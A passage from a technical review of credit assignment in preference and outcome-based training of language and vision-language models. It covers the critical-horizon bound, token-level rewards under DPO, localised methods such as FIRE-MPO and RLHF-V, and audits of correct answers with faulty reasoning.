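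Sullivan and Koller also found that a good response can become less likely when other responses with the same opening fail, because the factor $|\lambda|$ multiplies the push on a shared opening by the number of responses that share it. In a toy task, a small model chose left or right four times. One path received the highest reward, the other paths that started with the same move received a penalty, and all the rest received a moderate reward. In one setting, GRPO models found the best path early in training but never produced it in the last 50 steps. Dividing each token's contribution by $|\lambda|$ led models to take the best path 75% of the time. On five mathematics benchmarks, the same change gave higher accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons, though many of the gains were smaller than the margins of error.

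### How the signal from an early step fades

The coarseness argument starts from the distance between a step and the final outcome. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studies how well a learner can judge a step from final outcomes alone, both in factories and in language model reasoning. Emadi groups partial solutions by meaning, for example as on track or off track. Later steps can spoil a good start or repair a bad one, so good and bad starts become harder to tell apart from the outcome as more steps follow.

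A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the difference can remain after one step. If a solution switches between "on track" and "off track" with probability $p$ at each step, then $\eta = (1-2p)^2$. With a 4% chance of switching, $\eta$ is about 0.85.

Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much the solution's state right after step $t$ depends on whether that step was right or wrong. (Emadi uses the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Each later step leaves at most a fraction $\eta$ of this difference, and $H-t$ steps remain, so the outcomes differ by at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. To tell two distributions apart, a learner needs roughly one sample divided by the difference between them, or more:

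$$n \gtrsim \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the distance gives

$$H - t \;\lesssim\; H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

The critical horizon is the distance from the end beyond which outcomes cannot reliably show whether a step was right, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the distance past the horizon.

Emadi's worked example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. With $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, the horizon is $\ln 2000 / \ln(1/0.85) = 7.60/0.163$, or about 47 stages, so the final test cannot assess the earliest stages. One inspection halfway through would put every stage within the horizon. With $\eta = 0.90$, the horizon is 72 stages and the final test is enough. At $\eta = 0.85$, doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by only about four stages, and a horizon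 of 100 stages would take about 57 million wafers.

Emadi confirmed the formula on simulated chains in which $\eta$ was known. With $\eta=0.7$ and 1,000 samples, a simple test fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, compared with the formula's limit of 26. Emadi didn't measure $\eta$ for a real model's reasoning, so 47 and 72 illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any vision-language model.

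The count $n$ includes only outcomes that bear on the same question. All 10,000 wafers go through the same stage, so all of their outcomes count, but a model that describes 10,000 photographs makes different mistakes in each. If a developer samples 16 responses to one photograph and the other numbers stay the same, the horizon is only about seven steps.

Sampling more responses to the same question helps less than one might expect. If the outcomes of $W$ responses have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they reduce the noise in an average only as much as

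$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent responses would. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 responses are worth about five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 responses were worth 2.2. Since the number of samples enters the horizon through a logarithm, a factor of 2.2 adds only about five steps at $\eta=0.85$.

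That correlation probably comes more from the questions than from the responses. A model's separate attempts at the same question are independent draws, but their outcomes look correlated across a whole dataset because some questions are easier than others. GRPO removes much of this correlation by subtracting the group's average reward. The cap therefore matters more for estimating how good a model is in general than for finding which step of one solution went wrong, though the logarithm applies either way.

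Emadi raises a separate objection to additive scores. If a model takes 100 independent steps, each correct with probability 0.99, it gets 99 right on average, but its chance of getting all 100 right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. So if one wrong step ruins a proof, a reward for the number of correct steps will give many failed proofs nearly full marks. A reward for complete success avoids this error but is hard to learn from, because at 95% accuracy per step its gradient is about 0.006 times that of the additive reward. This difficulty would remain even if a developer had a correct label for every step.

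### Where the results part

Emadi says that deep reasoning chains fall outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage worsens exponentially with length. This is true if the state is the full text, but less clear if states stand for meanings, such as "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". In Emadi's example with these three states, each has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, so no model can visit any of them more than ten times as often as another model does. The signal still fades in this example, even though coverage of the states is good.

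Both results can hold for such a chain because the learners have different information. Emadi's bound covers tests that use only the outcomes, while the least-squares learner is also given the states each response went through. It could estimate the final state's value from the labels, and how often each state leads to the next from the responses. But it would have to recognise "on track" and "minor error" from the text, a judgement the labels don't include.

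The form of the reward matters at least as much as coverage. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) follow up the 2025 theorem, which Xie co-authored. They show that when the reward is a sum, learning from totals takes a number of responses proportional to $H^4$, compared with a known lower limit of $H^3$ when every step has a label. The extra factor of $H$ is unavoidable even in a problem with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes entirely from merging $H$ rewards into one number. Learning from preferences between responses has the same leading dependence on length.

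Learning from outcomes can be much harder when a response earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie construct problems of this kind in which coverage is good ($C_{\text{sa}} \le 2$) but any method that learns from outcomes needs exponentially many responses. Like a failed attempt at a combination lock, a score of 0 doesn't show which steps were right. Their bound implies that getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least $2^{H-2}$ labelled responses in the worst case.

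| Steps | Extra factor in labels when rewards add up | Fewest labelled responses when every step must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 256 |
| 20 | 20 | 262,144 |
| 40 | 40 | about 275 billion |

The middle column omits constant and logarithmic factors. The last column shows that the effect of all-or-nothing feedback depends heavily on the length of the response. It is a small disadvantage over five steps but makes the method impractical over forty.

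It is also a worst case, and most models in training are far from it. The outcomes in these problems are uninformative because almost every response fails. Suppose instead that a model never recovers from an error and that 99 steps follow a given step. If the model gets each later step right 99% of the time, a correct step leads to success in 37% of attempts and a wrong one never does, so a few dozen attempts would be enough to tell them apart. At 90% accuracy, a correct step leads to success only about once in 34,000 attempts. Under the same all-or-nothing reward, then, how well outcomes identify a bad step depends heavily on how accurate the model already is on the other steps.

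*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds the same divide when a sequence is cut into $m$ segments and each segment receives feedback. If the feedback is a sum of rewards, using more segments helps little. If it is binary, the bounds on regret (the reward lost while learning) depend on $\exp(H r_{\max}/(2m))$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the sequence and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. When $H r_{\max}$ is 20, the exponential falls from about 22,000 with one segment to about 12 with four. Even coarse localisation could therefore be valuable when feedback is binary.

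Learning from totals can also be inefficient when the total is a plain sum of step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that gathers its own data during training. Under a coverage condition, the paper's method needs at most roughly $H$ times as much data as learning from step rewards. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem, with a plain sum as the total, where the data needed grows exponentially with $d$, the number of dimensions in the description of the rewards. With step rewards, it grows only as $d^2$. Totals may therefore be insufficient even for short responses.

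*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a moderate gap between outcome labels and step labels in the number of labelled examples needed to train a verifier, a model that checks solutions. It distinguishes this from the question that Jia and colleagues asked. Under an assumption about the steps that it calls chain non-redundancy, outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, where $n$ is now the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the measured ratio for 20 steps was 4.8. At a ratio of five, a developer could reasonably choose outcome labels if step labels cost more than five times as much.

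### Descriptions, visual reasoning and perception

Descriptions of images fit the additive case fairly well. An invented vase does not make the sentence about the mugs false, and a judge who compares two descriptions probably weighs several merits and faults against each other. Some errors do outweigh everything else, as when a radiology report is useless because it names the wrong lung. The claims in a description also depend little on their order. A learner could therefore judge each claim against the image and ignore the text before it, which would restore some of the coverage lost with token-by-token states. Ren and Xie note that theory permits looser measures of coverage along these lines, which count only differences that can change the value of a candidate reward function.

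Coverage remains a problem because a claim about a particular photograph recurs only in responses to that photograph. With two responses per photograph, the labels provide far too few constraints to determine which individual claims are correct. A learner has to combine evidence from many photographs, which requires knowing what objects such as vases look like.

Visual reasoning with a final-answer reward is closer to all-or-nothing, although two mistakes can cancel. Perception errors also tend to come early, since a model usually reads the diagram before it calculates, and Emadi's bound affects early steps most. This may not matter much for a solution of five or ten steps. Even if half the signal disappeared at each step, 10,000 relevant outcomes would be enough to recover signal from 11 steps back. The effect of a misreading may also fade less than that of other errors. If a model reads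 an angle as 80° and then calculates correctly, the mistake carries through to the final answer. Multiple-choice questions weaken the signal, because a wrong solution can reach the right option by luck, and Emadi shows that noise in the final check shortens the horizon.

These results all treat a step's reward as a function of a state that the learner can observe, so they do not model perception. The experiments use simulated tasks or text-only mathematics. Jia and colleagues also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. In the kitchen example, this means that at least one candidate can detect whether the photograph contains a vase. If the reward model cannot detect this, more labels will not help.

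A reward model that receives the image may still fit the labels without checking the response against it. Li and colleagues' reward models did almost as well without the images, so a function of the wording alone can match the labels nearly as closely as one that checks the image. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weakness in general terms. It proves that a model trained only to predict outcomes must encode information about the steps in its written reasoning, provided that the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right. The guarantee weakens if the model can predict the outcome from the input by a shortcut.

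Repeated sampling can locate a misreading only if the model sometimes reads the image correctly. If half the responses to a geometry problem read the angle as 80° and fail, while the other half read 60° and succeed, the difference in outcomes suggests that misreading the angle caused the failures. But every response starts from the same visual tokens, so a model may misread the same detail every time. If it does, the right reading never appears in the data, the coverage coefficient is infinite, and no number of outcome labels on that model's own responses can identify the mistake.

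## Do response-level signals reward the right things in practice?

In theory, training on whole-response labels could reinforce either the words that made an answer good or anything else that preferred answers have in common. Some researchers have examined which tokens the implicit reward favours in models trained with DPO. Others have checked the reasoning behind answers that a final-answer reward would count as correct.

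### Token rewards in text-only models

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so anyone with the trained model and its reference model can compute each token's part of it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived what that part should represent. If a model fits the preferences as well as possible, then

$$\hat r_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward of token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward for the token itself, and $V_t$ measures, just before the model writes that token, how well the response can still turn out. A token gets a low implicit reward if it is bad in itself or worsens what can follow. In the kitchen description, "vase" should lose reward when the model writes it, and the later sentence about the cat should not lose reward because of the vase.

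DPO can provably represent any token-level reward function in this form, apart from differences that change no preference, but whether it learns the right function depends on the data.

To see what response-level preferences teach a model, researchers trained a text-only model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts, with no labels on individual words. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed "38k" to "250k" and "entry level" to "management". Both errors stood out in the token rewards, even though the second came after the first, while the rest of the summary kept roughly the same rewards. In two other summaries, the token rewards singled out a "busted knee" that a runner with shin splints never had, and an iPhone in a question about video cameras.

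Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a large-scale study. The three errors are blatant, and the text of the post contradicts them. A vision-language model has to check "vase" against the photograph, which is harder. The reward models that Li and colleagues trained could predict most preferences without the image.

The same paper explains why a correct phrase can lose probability during DPO. Averaged over what the reference model would write, the implicit reward of a token is

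$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r_t] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, is never negative, so the average log-ratio can only fall from its starting value of zero. If the reference model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses are then typical of the reference model's output, so their rewards should fall too. In the summarisation run, the rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. DPO can therefore rank a pair correctly and still make the good response less likely, because probability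 moves to text that is in neither response.

The tokens with the largest rewards also change during training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a text-only Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and followed 200 samples through 15 checkpoints, ranking tokens by the size of their implicit reward. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were also in the top fifth late in training. Chance would give 20%, so the early ranking partly predicts the later one. Earlier work had found that the implicit reward gives too much weight to punctuation and line breaks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects an early stage of training. But a ranking can become stable without being correct, and they did not check whether the top-ranked tokens deserved large rewards.

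Their own method multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit. A small network sets the credit from the size of the token's current reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that point, and keeps updating it during training. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. Computing the credits once, early in training, and then freezing them gave only 41.2%. The answers also became about a fifth longer, but the length-corrected win rate still rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

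The method used the same response-level labels as DPO, so its gains suggest that those labels contain some information about individual tokens that equal weighting doesn't use. However, the drop on MT-Bench makes it hard to say whether the method credited the right tokens.

### A contest over X-ray reports

In a larger test on medical images, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared three models that started from the same reference model. The first was trained with ordinary DPO, and the second with MMedPO, which gives more weight to clinically important pairs but still assigns one score per response. The third was trained with their own method, FIRE-MPO, which rewards only the words that differ between the two responses.

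They had all three models score the reference reports from IU-Xray (a collection of chest X-rays) and a version of each report with medical errors. The models scored identical text because log-ratios are comparable across models for the same token after the same text. They did not compare tokens within one model, because each token's log-ratio includes a change in $V$ that depends on its position.

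A tagging program marked the medical tokens, such as findings, anatomical locations and measurements. For each correct report, the model with the highest sum of log-ratios over these tokens won. For each report with errors, the model with the lowest sum won, because a good model should penalise the wrong medical words. The same comparison on the non-medical tokens served as a control. By chance, each model would win a third of the time.

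| Contest | Won by DPO | Won by MMedPO | Won by FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens, correct reports | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Medical tokens, incorrect reports | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Other tokens, correct reports | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Other tokens, incorrect reports | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

DPO won far fewer than a third of the comparisons on medical tokens and slightly more than a third on other tokens. FIRE-MPO won most comparisons on both correct and incorrect reports, so it seems to have learned something about which medical words are right. A model that had only learned to favour medical vocabulary would do well on the correct reports and badly on the incorrect ones.

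The 14.0% is how often DPO gave medical tokens a higher total reward than the other methods did, not the share of DPO's reward that falls on those tokens. If the totals on medical tokens in every correct report were 2.0 for DPO, 2.1 for MMedPO and 2.2 for FIRE-MPO, DPO would never rank first, even though it gave those tokens 91% as much reward as FIRE-MPO did. The paper does not report the sizes of the gaps.

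The contest also does not isolate the effect of response-level training. MMedPO also uses one score per response, yet it won nearly twice as often as DPO on correct reports. FIRE-MPO may have had an advantage, since the incorrect reports came from preference pairs built for it. And the tagger marks every clinical term, including unimportant ones. The result is good evidence that DPO puts less reward on medical content than the alternatives do, but it doesn't show how much less.

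### Learning the style of the reference answer

Expert preference labels are expensive in medicine, so developers often use the dataset's reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The reference answers are usually shorter and more structured, so a model can learn to tell the two apart by style rather than by medical content.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO on such pairs learned to match the length of the reference answers. The models became better at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one, but their medical accuracy stayed low. A developer watching only ranking accuracy would have thought training was going well.

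They then compared ways of building the pairs, using HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model with seven billion parameters. On open-ended questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, the model scored 47.49% before preference training. Training on reference answers paired with the model's own answers brought it to 47.77%. They also edited the model's own answers so that the preferred and rejected versions differed only in medical content, and training on those pairs raised accuracy to 55.38%. The loss was the same in both cases. It was evidently plain DPO, since the scores for the edited pairs match the paper's main DPO results.

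Whether the two responses share a style seems to matter more than which style they share. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with mostly short answers, pairs written entirely in the terse style of the references gave 61.20% overall, compared with 58.09% for pairs in the model's own style and 57.42% for mismatched pairs.

This is the superficial bias that Yu and colleagues had warned about, and it was large enough to cancel most of the benefit of training. Using pairs of responses written in the same style removed it, without a finer label in the loss.

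### Rewarding only the words that differ

FIRE-MPO starts from pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other. If the model's answer is wrong, a second model replaces only the faulty phrases with correct information, and the edited version becomes the preferred response. If the answer is right, the second model adds a plausible medical error to make the rejected response. In reports, it may change at most two or three words per sentence.

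The loss then counts only the tokens in the changed phrases. Writing $\hat r^{\,S}$ for the implicit reward summed over those tokens alone, and leaving out the question, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r^{\,S}(v,y^+) - \hat r^{\,S}(v,y^-)\big) + \gamma \log\sigma\big(\hat r^{\,S}(v',y^-) - \hat r^{\,S}(v',y^+)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is DPO restricted to the changed phrases. The second uses a corrupted image $v'$ and has a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1. A segmentation model finds the region that the question is about, such as a lesion, and noise is added only there to make $v'$. If the question is about the whole image, weaker noise is added everywhere.

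The loss reverses the preference on the corrupted image. If noise covers an opacity in the left lung on an X-ray, the loss favours "right" over "left". The aim is to stop the model from giving the correct answer when the evidence for it is gone. This is an odd way to teach caution, because the favoured response is another definite answer rather than an admission that the image is unclear.

The FIRE-MPO paper compares its method with five others on HuatuoGPT-Vision and on a general-purpose Qwen3-VL model with four billion parameters. RRPO and Mask-DPO are earlier methods that also reward only the parts of responses that differ. The averages below combine accuracy on SLAKE and VQA-RAD with the GREEN score, which measures the medical correctness of the chest X-ray reports.

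| Training | Text that receives the reward | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | None | 61.21 | 63.24 |
| DPO | Whole response | 64.46 | 62.73 |
| mDPO | Whole response | 64.82 | 63.87 |
| MMedPO | Whole response | 66.40 | 64.90 |
| RRPO | Differing parts | 68.15 | 65.26 |
| Mask-DPO | Differing parts | 61.52 | 66.12 |
| FIRE-MPO | Differing parts | 69.71 | 67.41 |

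On Qwen3-VL, all three localised methods beat all three response-level ones, and DPO made the model slightly worse. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, Mask-DPO beat DPO on both the closed and the open questions of SLAKE and VQA-RAD, but finished almost three points below it overall because its reports had a GREEN score of 58.42, against 71.66 for DPO.

This is probably because a loss on a few tokens has to change their probabilities a lot. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.3 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 3 in total. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, that is 0.03 each, which changes a token's probability by about 3%. If only four tokens count, it is 0.75 each, which more than doubles or halves the probability. The large parameter changes this requires can also disturb text that the loss ignores, and a report has much more of that text than a short answer does.

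FIRE-MPO counters this with a regulariser, a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Each divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. The first term penalises the model for giving low probability to wording that is likely under the reference model, and the second for giving high probability to wording that is unlikely under it. The terms have equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$). The formula covers every token, but the paper's pseudocode applies the penalty only to the changed phrases.

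Without the regulariser, the GREEN score on HuatuoGPT-Vision fell by 22.28 points, from 80.70 to 58.42. Either of the regulariser's terms alone prevented this drop, with scores of 78.84 for the first and 80.98 for the second. The score and average without a regulariser are identical to Mask-DPO's, so the two drops appear to be one result reported twice.

The regulariser also makes it hard to attribute FIRE-MPO's lead to localisation. RRPO, the other localised method that did well on HuatuoGPT-Vision, has the same kind of regulariser. The experiments don't include ordinary DPO with such a regulariser, so they don't show how much of the gap the regulariser alone would close.

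One experiment separates the effect of the pairs from that of the loss, though the loss here includes the regulariser and the corrupted images. On SLAKE, DPO scored 62.0 with pairs in the style of the reference answers. Switching only to FIRE-MPO's loss gave 63.8, and switching only to its edited pairs gave 64.3. Making both changes gave 68.1. The edited pairs therefore helped a response-level loss slightly more than the localised loss helped ordinary pairs, and each change produced a larger gain when combined with the other.

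Adding the corrupted images had little effect, raising the average on HuatuoGPT-Vision from 69.34 to 69.72 and lowering the GREEN score by about one point. The location of the corruption mattered much more, since blacking out the whole image instead of the relevant region brought the average down to 60.74. In the later layers, the model trained with FIRE-MPO kept more attention (how strongly it weights each part of the image as it writes) on the relevant region than the model trained with DPO, which looked much like the untrained model. All of these results concern radiology and models of four to seven billion parameters.

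### Scoring sentences and scoring objects

The FIRE-MPO contest concerns rewards that a model learned from labels. In *Fine-Grained Verifiers*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether an automatic score for a whole sentence can detect hallucinations at all. They had LLaVA-1.5, an early open vision-language model, caption 5,000 photographs, and used the model's own vision encoder as the scorer. The encoder had learned from pairs of images and text, so it can represent both as lists of numbers and measure how well they match.

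One study scored each object word against the photograph, and then each sentence. Hallucinated objects generally got lower word scores than real ones. The sentence scores hardly separated the two groups, peaking between 60 and 70 for both.

Part of this overlap follows from the design. "Three mugs and a vase stand on the table" gets one sentence score, which is counted once for the hallucinated vase and again for the real mugs and table. No scorer, however accurate, could separate the objects within that sentence. The experiment therefore illustrates the coarseness argument more than it tests it. It is also weak evidence about human judges, who can notice a vase that a similarity score averages away. Sentence scores had almost no reported correlation with BLEU and ROUGE (−0.01 for each), but those metrics count words shared with a reference caption and are poor measures of accuracy.

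Their training method, FiSAO, turns the word scores into rewards. An object word gets a positive reward if its score is clearly above the average for real objects and a negative one if clearly below the average for hallucinated objects. All other words get zero. They compared FiSAO with three methods that train on preference data, using two measures of hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions.

| Training | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated |
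|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 11.3% |
| VLFeedback preferences | 40.3% | 13.2% |
| Human preferences | 38.7% | 11.3% |
| POVID | 35.2% | 8.3% |
| FiSAO | 39.9% | 9.9% |

VLFeedback and human preferences both reduced the share of captions with a hallucination by about 15 points, but neither reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated. The models may have learned to mention fewer objects, which would make a caption less likely to contain an error without making any single claim more reliable. The paper does not report how many objects the captions mentioned, so this is only a guess.

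FiSAO, developed by Cui and colleagues, improved both hallucination measures. But POVID, which also trains on preference pairs, did better on both, so finer rewards were not necessary for a large improvement. On a second model, InstructBLIP, FiSAO had the fewest hallucinations on both measures. FiSAO also needed no extra preference labels, which may be the stronger argument for it.

### Correct answers with wrong steps

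Final-answer rewards also reinforce lucky answers, and how much this matters depends on how common such answers are. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted them for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. They drew 100 questions that the model had answered correctly from each of six multiple-choice benchmarks and compared its reasoning by hand with the published solutions.

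| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 24.1% | 64 of 100 |
| MMMU | 45.7% | 30 of 100 |
| MathVerse | 57.7% | 16 of 100 |
| We-Math | 62.5% | 15 of 100 |
| M3CoT | 65.5% | 14 of 100 |
| ScienceQA | 73.7% | 11 of 100 |

The share of faulty reasoning averages 25 in 100 and rises at every step as accuracy falls. Two other models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the same responses and found averages of 22 and 23 in 100.

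Guessing would produce this pattern. If every MMMU question has four options and the model guesses whenever it can't solve one, an accuracy of 45.7% means that it solves 27.6% of the questions and guesses another 18.1% correctly. About 40% of its correct answers would then be lucky, somewhat more than the 30% that the audit found. So the problem is worst on the questions that are hardest for the model, where it also has the most to learn.

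Lucky answers don't necessarily make training favour faulty reasoning. If sound reasoning always reaches the correct option and faulty reasoning reaches it a quarter of the time, sound reasoning still gets more reward on average. The danger is greater on questions where the model never reasons soundly, because all the reward then goes to lucky guesses and GRPO reinforces whatever was written before them. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on final answers missed the shades of colour the question asked about and invented a point that wasn't in the picture, but still picked the correct option.

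When Wang and colleagues trained a model on geometry problems with a reward for the final answer alone, accuracy rose by 5.6 points with multiple-choice questions and by 12.0 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Making the answer harder to guess can therefore improve a response-level signal a good deal.

As another remedy, they cut a response short, add slight noise to the image, and let the model finish the response several times. The response gets a bonus if the continuations agree. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 64.5% with GRPO, and from 57.8% to 65.5% with RLOO, a related algorithm. The bonus still applies to the whole response, and a model that misreads the image the same way every time would still get the full bonus.

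In the hand audit, 127 of 600 correct answers had faulty reasoning after training with the bonus, compared with 150 before training. Chance could plausibly explain a drop of that size. The audit did not cover the model after training with the final-answer reward alone, which would have been the most useful comparison. It therefore shows that faulty reasoning is common among correct answers, but not that final-answer rewards make it more common.

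Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, examined models that had already gone through training for reasoning. They chose four, ThinkLite-VL, OpenVLThinker, MM-Eureka and Ocean-R1, all based on the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. They separated the sentences that describe the image from those that reason about it, and defined the unfaithful perception rate as

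$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{perception sentences that the image does not support}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

Claude 4 Sonnet did the judging. On 300 samples, its agreement with two human annotators (where 1 is perfect) was 0.93 for telling perception from reasoning. It was only 0.69 for deciding whether a perception sentence was right, so the rates are approximate.

ThinkLite-VL had a per-sentence misreading rate of 8.4% on MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual differences. At that rate, if each response had five sentences of the kind measured and errors were independent, about 36% of responses would contain at least one misreading. The 8.4% figure covers both correct and incorrect responses, so it isn't directly comparable to the 25 in 100 from the other audit.

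Uppaal and colleagues then tested the effect of removing the misreadings. A second model checked each step, and ThinkLite-VL rewrote any perception sentence that the checker rejected.

| Checker | Unfaithful perception rate | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

The perception sentences ended up almost equally accurate with the first two checkers, yet final-answer accuracy rose with one and fell with the other. If written perception and final answers were closely linked, both should have risen. According to the paper, a model may reach its answer directly from its internal representation of the image and write the reasoning as a justification. In that case, the final answer reveals little about the sentences before it, so a reward based on the answer would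 be a poor way to correct them.

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, the source of the 67.0% figure mentioned earlier, examined 200 wrong answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained with GRPO and attributed that share of them to perception errors. This is compatible with a rate of 8.4% per sentence, because one misread angle can ruin a long, otherwise correct solution. However, the 67.0% figure depends on assigning each failure a single cause, and in the wrong responses that Lin and colleagues annotated, perception and reasoning errors always occurred together.

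The 67.0% describes the failures that remained after training on final answers, but it doesn't show that the coarse reward caused them. Some misreadings may start in the vision encoder, before the model generates any text. If the visual tokens don't distinguish 60° from 80°, marking "80°" as the error trains the language model to avoid that reading in that problem but doesn't help it read the next diagram.

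## What do corrections to sentences and phrases add?

An annotator who notices that the vase in the kitchen description isn't in the photograph can mark the sentence, score it, or replace the false words, as well as prefer another description. Researchers have trained vision-language models on all three kinds of correction and on automatic substitutes for them, and they usually report fewer hallucinations than with response-level training. But many comparisons change the training data as well as the loss, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from knowing where the error is.

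### Rewriting the false segments

Much of this work builds on RLHF-V, which Yu and colleagues released in 2023. They collected 1,400 prompts and had Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, respond to them. Annotators then rewrote the false segments of each response and left the rest unchanged. The corrected version is the preferred response and the original is the rejected one. The responses average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes.

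Gunjal and colleagues had earlier asked annotators to mark the inaccurate parts of responses, then trained a model to avoid them. Yu and colleagues object that marking errors, unlike correcting them, doesn't teach the model what to write instead. A model that learns only that 11:50 is the wrong time for the clock tower could switch to 11:20, which is also wrong.

### A heavier weight on the corrected words

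Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. RLHF-V uses a variant called dense DPO, which replaces that sum with a weighted average:

$$s_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v,q,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v,q,y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

Here $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores.

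Suppose a response has 64 tokens and annotators corrected 8 of them. In ordinary DPO, the corrected tokens make up 8/64 of the score, or 12.5%. With $\gamma = 5$, each corrected token counts five times and the other 56 count once, so $N$ is 40 + 56 = 96 and the corrected tokens' share rises to 40/96, or about 42%, which is still less than half.

Dividing by $N$ also shrinks the weight on every token. RLHF-V sets $\beta$ to 0.5, so ordinary DPO with that value would multiply every token's log-ratio by 0.5. Dense DPO multiplies it by about 0.026 for a corrected token and 0.005 for an unchanged one. The margin between the two responses therefore grows much more slowly, and the loss keeps pushing the model away from the reference model for longer. Dense DPO thus tends to move the model further than ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$, as well as emphasising the corrected words.

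### 200 corrected responses against 2,200 rankings

Yu and colleagues tested the RLHF-V model on MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts for which people mark the hallucinations in each response. The model hallucinated in 55.5% of its responses, compared with 74.7% for Muffin. Half of that drop came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with human answers, which lowered the rate to 65.1% without using any corrections. But fine-tuning on VQAv2 did not reduce invented or misnamed objects, which appeared in 33.6% of responses before it and 34.3% after it. Training on the corrections lowered that figure to 21.9%.

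The model also became less likely to invent objects that are typical of a scene. For the ten most common living-room objects, LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% in living rooms. The RLHF-V model's rates were 5.5% and 8.0%. For common street objects, however, the RLHF-V model's rate was still twice as high in street scenes (4.6%) as it was overall (2.3%).

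The team also trained the model on 2,200 rankings about hallucination, taken from the crowdworkers' comparisons in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Training on just 200 corrected responses lowered the hallucination rate to about the same level as training on these rankings did.

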